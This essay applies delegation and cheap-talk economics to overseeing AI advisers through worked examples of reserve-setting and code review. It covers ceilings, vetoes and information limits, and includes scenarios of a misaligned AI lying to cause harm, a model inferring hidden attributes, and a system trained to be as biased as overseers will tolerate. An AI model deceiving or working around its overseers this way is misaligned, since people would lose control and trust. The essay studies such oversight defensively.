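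The reserve decision suggests how this could happen. Suppose the system leans only 0.01 high but does not account for a pending lawsuit that will, on average, require an extra 0.31 of the budget. Its reserves would then be 0.30 too low on average, and the officer would do better without it. If it leaned 0.1 high and the lawsuit required an average of 0.1, the two errors would cancel. Its preferred reserve would then match hers on average, and it could report honestly. Many AI advisers lack this kind of information because they have little to go on beyond the documents they are given.

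The officer may have her own information about the lawsuit. If she keeps the decision, she can combine that information with the system's advice. If she delegates, she has to pass her information to the system, and then she, rather than the system, has a reason to distort, because she knows the system will add 0.1 to its estimate.

Suppose the right reserve is the sum of two independent amounts, one known only to the system and the other only to the officer. If the two are equally uncertain, just as much information is lost when she reports to the system as when it reports to her, and delegation adds a loss of b², where b is the system's bias, so she should keep the decision. If her amount varies over a range only 0.4 times as wide as the system's, the system's information matters more, and at a bias of 0.1 she would lose 0.023 by delegating and 0.031 by deciding herself.

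Harris and Raviv (2005), in *Allocation of Decision-Making Authority*, analyze a chief executive and a division manager who each have private information. They show that a rise in the manager's bias can lead the executive to delegate a decision she would otherwise have kept, whereas in Dessein's model more bias can only weaken the case for delegation. In Harris and Raviv's model, a more biased manager makes worse decisions, but he also tells the executive less when she decides, and the second loss can outweigh the first. An overseer who learns that her AI adviser is more biased than she thought therefore can't conclude from that alone that she should take decisions back.

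#### Decisions that depend on each other

A city planning its bus service must choose how many buses to run and how many drivers to hire. These decisions are complements, because each extra bus is worth more when there are more drivers. Alonso shows that with complements a principal, here the city, can "trade control for information". If the city lets the agent choose the number of buses but keeps control of hiring, the agent will tell it more about the demand for bus travel than if the city controlled both.

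Sharing control works because the principal's own choice now depends on the agent's. She expects the agent to buy more buses than she would have bought, so she hires more drivers to match, and the agent has less need to exaggerate demand. The gain in information can exceed the cost of the extra buses if the conflict of interest is mild. When the two activities are substitutes, such as buses and trams on the same route, sharing control makes communication worse, and one side should make both decisions. In Alonso's model, the principal shares control only with an agent that wants to overstate demand.

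The need to coordinate can favour delegation for a different reason. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) studies firms with several divisions, where each manager knows their own local conditions but the managers' decisions have to fit together. It reports that when coordination matters more, the managers share more information with each other and less with headquarters. Leaving the decisions to them can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important. The same could hold for a city that uses separate AI agents for transport and housing, if the agents had the managers' incentives.

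#### An adviser that chooses what to find out

Many AI systems now run their own searches, so they influence what they learn as well as what they report. The expert in Deimen and Szalay's *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2019) likewise chooses what to learn. If he makes the decision, he finds out which action is best for himself and takes it. If he can only advise, that information helps him little, because the decision maker knows that his advice is self-serving and discounts it. In some environments he therefore gathers information equally useful to both of them, and communication beats delegation.

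An expert whose advice is discounted loses a great deal in fat-tailed environments, where extreme states are relatively common, according to Deimen and Szalay (2019) in *Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations*. The argument applies only if the expert anticipates the discount when deciding what to look up. A language model probably does not do this in the middle of a task. The company that trains the model might, if it lost customers whenever they suspected the model of looking only for evidence on one side.

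### One kind of task or every task

An organization that adopts an AI system usually has to decide which tasks to give it before knowing what particular decisions will come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025) addresses that choice. The principal doesn't know the agent's bias or how good its information is. She has to weigh how closely the agent's values match hers, how accurate its beliefs about the world are, and its reach, meaning the range of actions open to it. Reach also affects the problems the agent will face.

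According to the paper, a principal would delegate every decision to an agent that shares her values only if she totally trusts its beliefs, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she expects at least that amount too. If its values may differ from hers, the condition is stricter. She would have to agree with the agent's ranking of the available actions on learning exactly what it believes and wants. The paper concludes that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

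Dessein's condition helps explain why the demand is so high. A finance officer whose system is biased upward by 0.1 should let it set a reserve that could be anything from 0 to 1, but not one she already knows to within 0.2. However small the bias, she will know enough about some decision to do better without the system, so only an agent with no bias should be given every decision.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, a woman will be offered a bet that pays 1 − x dollars if it rains and costs her x if it doesn't, and she doesn't yet know x. She thinks rain is as likely as not. A forecaster who shares her payoffs is badly underconfident, giving rain a 60 per cent chance when it is certain and 40 per cent when it is impossible. She should still let him decide, whatever x turns out to be. At x = 0.55, she would refuse the bet, while he would accept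 it only on rainy days and win 45 cents each time. They would still disagree in some cases. If x were 0.9 and she heard him say 60 per cent, she would want to take the bet and he would turn it down.

Another example sets accuracy against misalignment. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances, and if she always opens it she earns 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the values that the box doesn't hold. If he wanted just what she wants, handing him the decision would be worth 2.33 to her. But his payoff from opening is hers plus 4 or hers minus 3, at even odds, so he sometimes opens a box that he should leave shut or leaves a good one unopened. Delegation is then worth 1.92, and she should decide for herself. (The paper's own totals put Bob much further behind, because they omit two of the twelve possible cases.)

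Access to better options can justify delegation on its own. In a third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to those and two better ones. If each box comes up equally often, she earns 0.67 on average and he earns 1.9. She could pay him a fee of up to about 1.2 and still do better than by choosing herself. If his worst option were better for her than her own best option, she should delegate to him even if he were trying to minimize her payoff.

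Reach can also do harm, since an AI system can take actions that a person can't, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may get into situations that a person would never face, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. The common model leaves this out because the finance officer and her system choose from the same range of reserves. If the system could also move the city's money between banks or borrow on its behalf, the loss from delegation might be much larger than b², even with the same bias.

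An overseer who faces the same kind of decision many times could try both delegating and asking for advice, then compare the results. The paper describes this as a bandit problem, in which one learns by repeated trials which option works best, and in its preliminary simulations this approach settled on the better choice. A software maintainer might try it with small documentation changes, where mistakes do little harm and are soon noticed. The method is less suitable as the stakes rise, and it would help little with a decision made only once a year, such as setting a city's reserve.

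## Limits, vetoes and the promise not to interfere

The finance officer can give the system part of the decision. She could let it set the reserve anywhere up to a ceiling, choose from a short list of figures, or propose a figure that she can only accept or reject. Holmström's theory covers all three arrangements, because it describes delegation by the set of actions the agent may take. In full delegation, the set contains every action.

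*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) credits Holmström with the argument that the officer can replace any rules for using the system's advice with a list of permitted actions. If she lists every action that could result under those rules and lets the system choose from the list, it will pick the same action in each state. When b is 0.1, for example, its advice leads her to either 0.15 or 0.65. If it could choose only between those two figures, it would choose 0.15 in exactly the states where it now reports "low". An officer who can bind herself to accept the system's choice can therefore do at least as well by delegating from a well-chosen list as by asking for advice, and she may do better with a different list.

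### The best ceiling

Since the system leans high, the officer needs only a ceiling, c. The system chooses x + b when that is below c, and c otherwise, so the ceiling binds in every state above c − b. In all those states she gets c, so c should be their average, which is halfway between c − b and 1:

c = (c − b + 1)/2

c = 1 − b

With a bias of 0.1 the ceiling is 0.9, and it binds when the right share is above 0.8. Below that point, the officer loses b² as she does under full delegation. Above it, she gets the midpoint of an interval of length 2b, which costs her (2b)²/12, or b²/3, on average. Her expected loss is therefore

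(1 − 2b)·b² + 2b·(b²/3) = b² − (4/3)b³

With the ceiling, her loss is 0.0087 at a bias of 0.1, compared with 0.01 under full delegation. At a bias of 0.3, where the ceiling is 0.7, her loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 if she delegates without a limit and 0.083 if she ignores the system.

The ceiling doesn't hurt her in any state. When the 0.9 ceiling binds, the right share is between 0.8 and 1, so she is never off by more than 0.1, and without the ceiling she would be off by 0.1 every time. Some of the gain at small biases comes from assuming that a system with full discretion could set a reserve above 1. If the city's budget is itself the limit, her loss under full delegation is 0.0093 at a bias of 0.1, and the ceiling reduces it very little.

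A ceiling matters more for a system that is too biased for full discretion. Full delegation beats the officer's own guess only if the bias b is below 0.289, while delegation with the best ceiling beats it for any b below 0.5. If she already knows that the right share lies between 0.2 and 0.4, both thresholds fall in proportion to the width of that range, to 0.058 and 0.1.

The formula assumes that she knows b. If she has only a rough idea of it, the best ceiling is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. Suppose the system is biased upward by either 0.02 or 0.18, with equal probability. The best ceiling is then about 0.87, and her expected loss is 0.013, compared with 0.016 under full delegation. Even if she badly misjudged the bias and set the ceiling at 0.9 when b was really 0.3, her expected loss would be 0.063, which is less than she would lose with no adviser.

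### When a range is not the best design

When all states are equally likely, the officer does best to allow every figure up to the ceiling, because any gap raises the average squared miss. Suppose she bans everything between 0.4 and 0.6. When the right share is 0.35, the system would choose 0.45 but must choose 0.40, so it misses by 0.05 instead of 0.1. When the right share is 0.45, it would choose 0.55 but moves up to 0.60, so it misses by 0.15. The average squared miss in these two states rises from 0.01 to 0.0125.

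Holmström proved this for the common model, and Ball and Gao (2023) trace later extensions in *Benefiting from Bias*. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias change with the state and found that a range is still best if the bias doesn't change too quickly. Otherwise, the principal should offer just two actions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterized the best set in general and showed that it is a range when the two sides' preferences are aligned enough.

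A gap becomes attractive if the states just below it are much more likely than those just above, because the officer then gains from the system moving down more often than she loses from it moving up. When the bias is constant, Ball and Gao's condition for ruling this out limits how fast the likelihood of states can fall. For a bias of 0.1, a range is best as long as the likelihood never falls fast enough to halve within about 0.07. A larger bias makes the condition stricter.

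A range also works badly if only a few states are possible. In the earlier example, the right reserve was 0.2 or 0.6, depending on a federal grant. A system with a bias of 0.1 that could choose any reserve up to 0.6 would choose 0.3 when the right reserve was 0.2. If it could choose only 0.2 or 0.6, it would choose correctly in both cases.

Ball and Gao add the problem that the agent has to work to learn the state. If his effort fails, he knows no more than the principal and takes the action that looks best to him on average. This uninformed favourite would be 0.6 for an agent with a bias of 0.1. The principal can give him a reason to learn more by banning the actions around it, which leaves a gap in his choices and makes staying uninformed worse for him. When the bias is small, the best set of allowed actions has both such a gap and a ceiling. Depending on how burdensome the effort is, the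 principal may even prefer an agent with a small bias to one with none. She can then punish ignorance with less harm to herself, because an unbiased agent's uninformed favourite is also her own.

A gap in the options would make sense for an AI system that tended to return a standard figure without reading the records, if its training had also made it responsive to the options it would face. Without that responsiveness, the gap would only remove a sensible answer.

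### The temptation to correct

Every set of permitted actions depends on the officer's promise not to change what the system chooses from it. Suppose the system sets the reserve at 0.40. The officer knows that it prefers a share 0.1 too high, so she can infer that the right share is 0.30, and she would now like to change the figure. If the system expects her to do so, it will choose 0.50 so that her correction brings the reserve to 0.40. They are then back in the game of advice, where she loses 0.031 instead of 0.0087.

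The officer is tempted to correct the system only when it chooses a share below the ceiling of 0.9, because those choices reveal the right share precisely. When it chooses 0.9, she learns only that the right share is above 0.8, and with that information she would have picked 0.9 herself. She therefore needs to commit only to not correcting choices below the ceiling.

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) treats a subordinate's authority as something the boss can take back, because she can always overturn the subordinate's decisions. She may still keep a promise not to interfere because breaking it would leave her worse off later.

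A rough calculation in the common model shows how strong that incentive is. The officer saves 0.01 this year by correcting 0.40 to 0.30. If the system then treats all her requests as requests for advice, she loses 0.031 a year rather than 0.01. She should therefore keep her promise if next year's loss matters to her at least a third as much as this year's. The promise is harder to keep when the bias is larger, because a correction then saves her more. At a bias just below 0.25, next year's loss has to matter three quarters as much as this year's.

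This deterrent works only if the agent remembers. A language model that starts each conversation afresh can't respond to a broken promise, so the officer could correct its figures every year without consequence, as long as its developer didn't train new versions on the corrections.

### Ruling options out

A principal can often rule out some decisions more easily than she can promise to accept whatever the agent picks. In *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) study a principal who can only rule out actions in advance. She then hears the agent's advice and chooses freely among the actions that remain. In their example, a university commits to an up-or-out tenure decision, which prevents it from raising a lecturer's pay without tenure or delaying the decision. It hears the department's recommendation but has not committed to following it.

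The finance officer could do something similar with a form that accepts only certain figures. With a bias of 0.1, Kolotilin and colleagues' results imply that the best figures to allow are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. When the right share is between 0.1 and 0.3, the system recommends 0.3. The officer infers that the right share is about 0.2, but the nearest figures on the form are 0.1 and 0.3, which are equally far away. She gains nothing by overruling the system, so she can follow its recommendation without having promised to.

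Her expected loss is 0.011, slightly more than under full delegation and about a third of her loss with ordinary advice. The list works because each figure on it is higher than the one she would have picked after hearing the recommendation. She uses the system's information somewhat less accurately but gets much better information in return.

More options are not always better. If the bias were a little below 0.1, a list of six figures would also be credible, but the officer should still use five. With six, the system would hardly ever recommend one particular figure, and including it would push the others into worse positions.

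Above a bias of about 0.197, this kind of limited authority is better than full delegation. At a bias of 0.3, ordinary advice is worthless to the officer. But if she limits herself to 0.34 and 0.66, the system will recommend the lower figure when the right share is below 0.2 and the higher one otherwise. Her loss then falls from 0.083 to 0.058, compared with 0.054 under the best ceiling. So an officer who can't make a full promise can still get most of its value, provided that the form stops her from entering 0.60. If she can have the software department add a figure, the system's incentive to exaggerate returns.

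### Vetoes

Many institutions let one body propose and another reject. Mylovanov's examples include company boards, lenders and the British parliament, which uses two procedures for legislation that ministers draft under delegated powers. Under the affirmative procedure, a measure takes effect only if parliament approves it, while under the negative procedure it takes effect unless parliament rejects it within 40 days. Software that lets an AI agent act unless somebody objects in time works like the negative procedure. In both cases, the value of the veto depends on what happens after a rejection, which economists call the default.

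Dessein found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The reserve decision illustrates why. Suppose a veto leaves last year's reserve of 0.5 in place, and the system's bias is 0.1. If the system proposes its true preference of 0.55, the officer concludes that the right share is 0.45 and vetoes the proposal because 0.5 is closer. She would veto any proposal between 0.5 and 0.7 for the same reason.

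The system has to adapt by either accepting 0.5 or proposing much more. In one equilibrium, every state between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to a reserve of 0.5, and every state between 0.6 and 0.8 leads to 0.9. The officer accepts 0.9 because the right share in those states averages 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. Her expected loss is 0.015, compared with 0.01 under full delegation. Other equilibria are better for her, but the best of those without randomization only matches full delegation.

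The veto does protect her against an extreme bias. She can always reject everything and keep 0.5, so her expected loss is at most 0.083, however biased the system is.

#### A default chosen in advance

Mylovanov shows that the result changes if the principal can choose the default. Let the officer set it at 0.9, the best ceiling. The system now proposes 0.40 when the right share is 0.30. She would prefer 0.30, but the only alternative to 0.40 is 0.90, so she approves. She approves every proposal up to 0.9 for the same reason and vetoes anything higher. The outcome is exactly that of the best ceiling, with a loss of 0.0087, and she has made no promise to approve anything. (Mylovanov's example describes the ceiling as binding only in states above 1 − b. It binds from 1 − 2b.)

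Mylovanov shows that, under fairly general conditions, a veto with the right default can reproduce any outcome the principal could get by committing to a set of permitted actions. The smaller the conflict of interest, the more extreme the default has to be. He also shows that more freedom after a rejection would make the principal worse off. If she could choose among several reasonable alternatives, she would overrule the agent too often, and the agent would distort his proposals in anticipation.

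A city seems unlikely to adopt this design as it stands, because rejecting a proposal would put nine tenths of the budget into reserve. The design works only if the officer cannot escape that outcome, and any council that saw it coming would find a way to avoid it. Milder versions are common, though. A maintainer who can reject a change but has no time to write a better one faces an unattractive default, so she is less likely to interfere with proposals that are good enough.

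#### Vetoes that keep bad proposals away

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, finds that a veto can be better than delegation however far apart the two sides' preferences are, within the range his model allows. This holds if the veto leads the agent to drop low-quality projects he would otherwise have carried out, and if such projects are likely enough.

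Mylovanov traces the disagreement between Dessein and Marino to the choice of default. Which of them is the better guide to a particular case also depends on what is being proposed. Setting a reserve means choosing a quantity, which a veto distorts. Much of the work that AI systems do for a software project consists of separate changes, many of which the project could do without. A maintainer's veto leaves the code as it was, which is a good default when the change is poor. The veto would satisfy Marino's first condition only if the system held back poor changes because it expected her to reject them. She must therefore reject them often enough to influence the system or the people who train it, which is difficult if she can't tell which ones are poor.

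Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, consider a proposer who needs approval to change the status quo but doesn't know what the veto-holder wants. The proposer can offer a menu instead of a single proposal. Under reasonable conditions, the proposer's best menu contains everything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal, and the veto-holder frequently gets exactly what she wants. If training had given a coding system a preference for large rewrites, and it couldn't predict how much change a maintainer would tolerate, it would serve that preference best by offering her versions of every size, but this would help her only if she could tell the versions apart.

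Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, ask when a veto is the best design for dealing with an agent whose preferences don't depend on the state, such as a salesman who wants the sale whatever the customer needs.

The table compares the arrangements for the reserve decision. Its second column gives the commitment that each one needs.

| Arrangement | What the officer must be unable to do | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
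|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Advice | Nothing | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Advice with a fixed list of options | Choose a figure off the list | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Full delegation | Interfere at all | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Ceiling at 1 − b | Change any figure up to the ceiling | 0.0087 | 0.054 |
| Veto with a default of 1 − b | Replace a proposal with anything but the default | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

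### Limiting what the AI is told

An overseer can also restrict the agent's information. Kolotilin and colleagues compare their arrangement with one that Maxim Ivanov studied, in which the principal keeps the decision but controls what the agent learns before he advises her. For a small bias b, her loss under Ivanov's arrangement is b²/3, a third of the loss under full delegation.

Suppose the finance officer's system learns only which fifth of the range contains the right share, for instance 0.2 to 0.4. Its best estimate is then 0.3, and with a bias of 0.1 it wants her to choose 0.4. She chooses 0.3 if it tells the truth and 0.5 if it claims the next bracket up. Both are 0.1 away from what it wants, so it gains nothing by lying, and she learns the bracket and loses 0.0033. A fully informed system could exaggerate slightly, but this one can only misreport by a whole bracket.

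The weakness of this arrangement is that something has to work out the right bracket and pass it to the system but not to the officer, and if she had a trustworthy source of that kind she would ask it directly. Fudenberg and Liang avoid this difficulty because their designer can decide what the AI sees knowing only how common each attribute is, without knowing what the information means.

The designer can't tell whether the AI shares her objective or wants to harm her, and the AI knows the truth either way. She gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The AI reports how the attribute relates to the need for treatment, and she treats a group if, according to the report, at least half of it needs treatment. A misaligned AI can lie, but she would catch it if its report contradicted what she already knows.

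In the example described at the start, 40 per cent of patients need treatment and an attribute marks a group of that size. The designer's payoff is 0.4 if an aligned AI reveals that the marked group is the one in need, and −0.6 if a misaligned AI points her to everybody else. Fudenberg and Liang call the choice of this attribute the trust point. At the distrust point, she tells the AI nothing and treats nobody, since fewer than half of patients need treatment. A hedge point lies between the two, where the attribute marks slightly less than 20 per cent of patients.

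| What the AI sees | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (distrust) | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute marking just under 20 per cent (hedge) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| An attribute marking 40 per cent (trust) | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The figure of 20 per cent comes from the requirement that the report match known facts. If the attribute marks 19 per cent of patients, the AI can't persuade the designer to treat the other 81 per cent. It would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which is 40.5 per cent of all patients and more than she knows to need it. It can only mislead her into treating the marked group. If the attribute marks 21 per cent, the AI can make the same false claim about the other 79 per cent and persuade her to treat them, though they are made up of 19 per cent who need treatment and 60 per cent who don't. The worst case then drops from −0.19 to −0.41, so giving the AI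 slightly more information more than doubles the possible harm.

The best point depends on how likely the designer thinks the AI is to be misaligned. In this example she should choose trust if the probability is below one third, the hedge if it is between one third and one half, and distrust if it is above one half. At 40 per cent, the hedge is worth 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.04, and trust is worth nothing.

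In Fudenberg and Liang's simplest case, a smaller share of patients needs treatment. If the designer knows that this share is 25 per cent, and gives the AI only an attribute that separates 1 per cent of patients from the other 99, a misaligned AI can cause at most 1 per cent of patients to wrongly receive treatment. An aligned AI can help at most 1 per cent. If the designer raises this limit, the possible benefit and harm increase by the same amount. This protection depends on only a clear minority of patients needing treatment. If half needed it, the AI could use the same attribute to get either the 1 per cent or the 99 per cent treated.

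A hospital usually has some information about its patients, such as age, that divides them into groups with different needs. Fudenberg and Liang show that a designer who grows more worried that the AI is misaligned should restrict it first where her own data are most informative. In one of their examples, 65 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another need treatment. She restricts the AI first in the 65 per cent group, where she can still let it single out 30 per cent of patients. In the other group, a restricted AI could single out only 4 per cent, so she would lose more of its potential help and restricts it there later. Once she thinks misalignment is more likely than not, she stops using the AI altogether.

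Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer limit how strongly an attribute can predict need. When at most a third of a group's patients need treatment, a moderately worried designer should choose attributes that identify some patients who definitely need it and pool everyone else. The AI can then provide decisive evidence for treating a patient, but never against it.

The misaligned AI in this model is a worst case, with aims exactly opposed to the designer's and complete knowledge of the truth. A system that prefers somewhat larger reserves, or a lower bar for accepting code, would do much less harm with the same information, so the recommended limits are stricter than an ordinary bias requires. The limits may also be hard to enforce. A designer can restrict a narrow prediction program to one attribute, but a language model that reads a patient's whole file sees thousands, and a capable one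 might use the remaining attributes to infer any that the designer removed.

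## When approving a recommendation amounts to delegating the decision

The finance officer can enter any figure, so she is always tempted to enter slightly less than her system recommends. A maintainer who can only accept or reject a software change cannot make small corrections. According to *Accept or Reject*, this limit changes how advice compares with delegation. An overseer with no information of her own either ignores her adviser or follows every recommendation. If she follows them, the outcome is the same as if the adviser made the decision.

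The paper's examples are loan officers whose pay depends on completed loans, division managers who propose projects to headquarters, and referees who advise journal editors. The model applies equally well to an AI system that reviews code.

### The software change, worked through

Suppose each change is either good or bad. The maintainer gains 1 if she accepts a good one, loses 1 if she accepts a bad one and gets 0 if she rejects. She expects 40 per cent of changes to be good. Without advice she rejects everything, because she would lose 0.2 per change on average by accepting.

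The AI system reads the code and forms a signal, s, between 0 and 1. High signals are more common for good changes (the density is 2s) and low signals for bad ones (the density is 2(1 − s)). Bayes' rule gives the chance that a change with signal s is good:

chance that it is good = 0.4s / (0.4s + 0.6(1 − s))

At a signal of 0.6 the chance is one half, so a system that shared the maintainer's payoffs would recommend every change with a signal above 0.6.

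Bias has a different scale here than in the reserve decision. A biased system gains 1 + b from a good change instead of 1, and loses 1 from a bad one, as she does. With b = 1 it values a good change twice as highly as she does, so it recommends acceptance whenever the chance that the change is good is at least one in three. In general it recommends acceptance above the signal

t = 1.5 / (2.5 + b)

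If the maintainer always follows the system, she accepts a share 1 − t² of the good changes and (1 − t)² of the bad ones. Her average payoff per change is

0.4(1 − t²) − 0.6(1 − t)² = (1 − t)(t − 0.2)

| Bias b | Signal needed | Good changes accepted (per cent) | Bad changes accepted (per cent) | Maintainer's payoff if she follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 64 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 82 | 33 | 0.13 |
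| 2 | 0.33 | 89 | 44 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 96 | 64 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 99 | 77 | −0.07 |

At a bias of 1, she does best to follow the system even though she knows it recommends too many changes. Five in eight of the changes it recommends are good, so she is better off accepting them than rejecting them all. Only about 15 per cent of the changes it advises against are good, so she rejects those. She would like to reject the changes with signals between 0.43 and 0.6, which make up 17 per cent of the total, but the system gives them the same recommendation as the best ones. She could keep them out only by rejecting everything it recommends, and she would lose more than she gained by doing that.

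More detailed advice wouldn't help her. If the system could recommend a change either strongly or weakly, she would reject the weak recommendations, so the system would strongly recommend every change that served its objective.

She follows every recommendation until b reaches 5, where she gains nothing from the advice. The share of all changes she accepts falls from 77 per cent just below that point to zero just above it, because above it she would lose by following the system. So formal authority is worth something to her only when the adviser is extremely biased. Below 5 she never wants to use her veto, so she doesn't need to promise not to interfere.

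The limit of 5 depends on what she expects before she hears the advice. If she expects a share p of changes to be good, and p is below one half, the limit is 1/(1 − 2p), which is 2.5 when p is 30 per cent and 10 when p is 45 per cent. If she expects at least half to be good, there is no limit. She would then accept every change even without advice, so only a recommendation to reject can change her decision, and she can easily believe that recommendation from a system biased toward accepting.

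She also needs to know much less about the bias than the finance officer does. Suppose the system's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 10. Following its recommendations gives her an average payoff of 0.045, so she follows them, although she would reject them all if she knew the bias was 10.

*Accept or Reject* also asks what bias an adviser would choose if it could commit to one in advance. An adviser with a bias below the limit would keep its own bias. An adviser with a bias of 10 would choose exactly 5, the largest bias at which the maintainer would still accept anything. A human adviser can hardly make such a commitment, but a developer comes close to making one by training a system. A developer that earned money from every accepted change would want a system that maintainers were only just willing to follow. Maintainers would then approve about three quarters of all changes and be no better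 off than with no adviser.

### Why two options differ from a full range

The reserve decision shows the effect of limited choice, as in the maintainer's case. Suppose the city council allows the finance officer only two figures, 0.3 and 0.7, and the system favors a share 0.1 above the right one. The officer would prefer 0.7 whenever the right share is above 0.5, and the system prefers it above 0.4. When the system recommends 0.7, she infers that the right share is between 0.4 and 1, which averages 0.7. When it recommends 0.3, the right share averages 0.2, which is closer to 0.3 than to 0.7, so she follows the recommendation in both cases.

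If she could enter any figure, she would enter 0.2 instead of 0.3 after the lower recommendation. When the right share is 0.4, the system's target is 0.5, which is 0.3 away from 0.2 but only 0.2 away from 0.7, so it switches to the higher recommendation. As she adjusts her figures in response, the system switches at lower and lower shares until the boundary settles at 0.3, as it does with ordinary advice. The council's rule, like the form with a fixed list of figures, helps her by preventing these corrections. Her average loss is 0.031 with a free choice and 0.027 with only the two figures.

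With a free choice, bias only makes the advice vaguer, but with two options it directly shifts the decisions. She chooses the higher reserve 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the maintainer who follows a system with a bias of 1 accepts 52 per cent of changes instead of 35.

Few real decisions have only two options. A maintainer can often ask for a revision or accept part of a change. Each extra option lets her treat a doubtful recommendation differently from a strong one, which gives a biased system a reason to hide its doubts. The model is most accurate when a person faces a queue of requests and can only approve or refuse each one.

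### Other ways the informed party gets its way

A free choice doesn't always protect the overseer. In *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2015), a car maker's American division runs a market study, and its European division chooses the design of a model for both markets. Customers' tastes in the two markets are similar but not identical, and nobody expects them to differ in a particular direction. Headquarters cares about both divisions equally and decides how accurately the study measures each market.

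Suppose the correlation between American and European tastes is 0.5. The best study measures European taste exactly and American taste with a good deal of noise. The American division uses both results to work out the best design for its own customers, and reports that design. Measured from the average taste, it is one third of the European result plus one third of the American result. The European division adopts the design unchanged because it is also the best available estimate of what Europeans want. The American division would have chosen the same design if it had made the decision itself.

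The European division gives up a lot in this equilibrium. The study found out exactly what the division's customers want, so the raw results would have let it give them precisely that. Instead, it receives a single figure that removes only half of its uncertainty, measured by the variance. The American division will share only its conclusion, because the evidence would let the Europeans choose a different design.

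Deimen and Szalay call this "uncertainty absorption," a term from March and Simon, who wrote in 1958 that it takes place when people draw inferences from evidence and communicate only the inferences. An AI system does the same when it reads a city's records and returns one figure. This is equivalent to delegation only if somebody tailors the adviser's information and the adviser has no systematic bias, so the equivalence wouldn't hold for a system whose figures were too high every year.

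The person who chooses what the adviser looks into may also have more control than he appears to. Deimen and Szalay cite a case from the 1950s in which a manufacturer's controller asked his staff to compare two consulting firms on a list of criteria. He accepted their recommendation and said it had been "entirely their decision". Deimen and Szalay think he could have steered the outcome without open manipulation by deciding which questions the staff examined. The case can't settle that, since nobody knows why the staff preferred the firm they chose.

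In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) study an expert who starts with no private information but can investigate at a cost that he alone bears. He wants the right decision as much as the principal does and differs from her only in his opinion of the odds. Suppose a president is 80 per cent sure that one of two policies is right. The right policy is worth 1 to both her and her minister, who could find out for certain which it is at a cost of 0.3. A minister who agreed with her about the odds would expect to gain only 0.2 by investigating, so he wouldn't do it. A minister who thought the odds were even would expect to gain 0.5, so he would investigate and always choose correctly.

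In Ilinov and colleagues' full model, the expert also decides how much to learn and about what, so his conclusions reflect his initial opinion, and the president might want to overrule him. They show that there is an equilibrium in which she follows every recommendation and the outcome is the same as if she had delegated the decision. The best expert for her leans the same way she does, but less strongly.

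They attach two warnings to the result. First, there are other equilibria in which the president learns less, or nothing, whereas delegation has a single outcome. Second, the result relies on every action being simply right or wrong. If the president were choosing a quantity, any disagreement about the odds would make her want to adjust the recommendation.

### A test of effective delegation

Three questions can tell whether an overseer who has kept the formal right to decide has in effect given the decision away:

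- Does she follow every recommendation?
- Could anything she knows, or will learn before she decides, make her reverse one?
- If the adviser's preferences changed and nothing else did, would her decisions change to suit them?

If the answers are yes, no and yes, the adviser controls the decision. The table applies the questions to the maintainer and the finance officer.

| Situation | Follows every recommendation? | Could her own information reverse one? | Do decisions change to suit the adviser? |
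|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer, bias below 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maintainer, bias above 5 | No, she rejects everything | No | No |
| Maintainer who can run useful tests | Not always | Yes | Partly |
| Officer with a free choice | No, she corrects for the bias | No | No, the advice gets vaguer but the average reserve stays the same |
| Officer with a veto and a default of 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes, up to 0.9 |

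The answers can differ because each question measures something different. The officer with a free choice knows no more about the city's needs than the one with a veto, but she doesn't let the system's preferences change the average reserve. The maintainer who runs tests may accept the system's recommendations nearly every time and still influence the decision, because she would reject a recommendation that failed a test. *Accept or Reject* finds that an overseer with information of her own does strictly better by keeping the decision than by delegating it.

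An organization can try to answer the question about preferences by experiment. So and Imas, like Betley and colleagues, varied the interests at stake and measured the effect on a model's advice. A software project could also measure the effect on people, by showing its maintainers recommendations from a cautious and an eager version of the same system, on similar changes, and comparing what they accepted. If the eager version raised acceptances by as much as it raised recommendations to accept, the maintainers' review would not be offsetting its eagerness.

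#### Why a low override rate proves little

Organizations often know only whether people follow recommendations, which they measure by the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reverse. Four hypothetical maintainers have never reversed one. Anna follows her system because she has checked its record. It is unbiased, and she earns 0.16 per change. Beth knows that her system has a bias of 1 but follows it because the alternative is to accept nothing, and she earns 0.13. Carla approves every recommendation without reading it. Her system is also unbiased, so she earns the same as Anna. Dora is just as inattentive, but her system has a bias of 10, and she loses 0.07 per change.

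All four have an override rate of zero. Anna is getting good advice, and Beth is deferring sensibly to worse advice. Carla and Dora are not overseeing anything, though Carla's results would not show it. A failing test would distinguish the two pairs, because Anna and Beth would reject the change while Carla and Dora would approve it as usual. To judge the quality of the advice, the project would have to find out how the accepted changes turned out.

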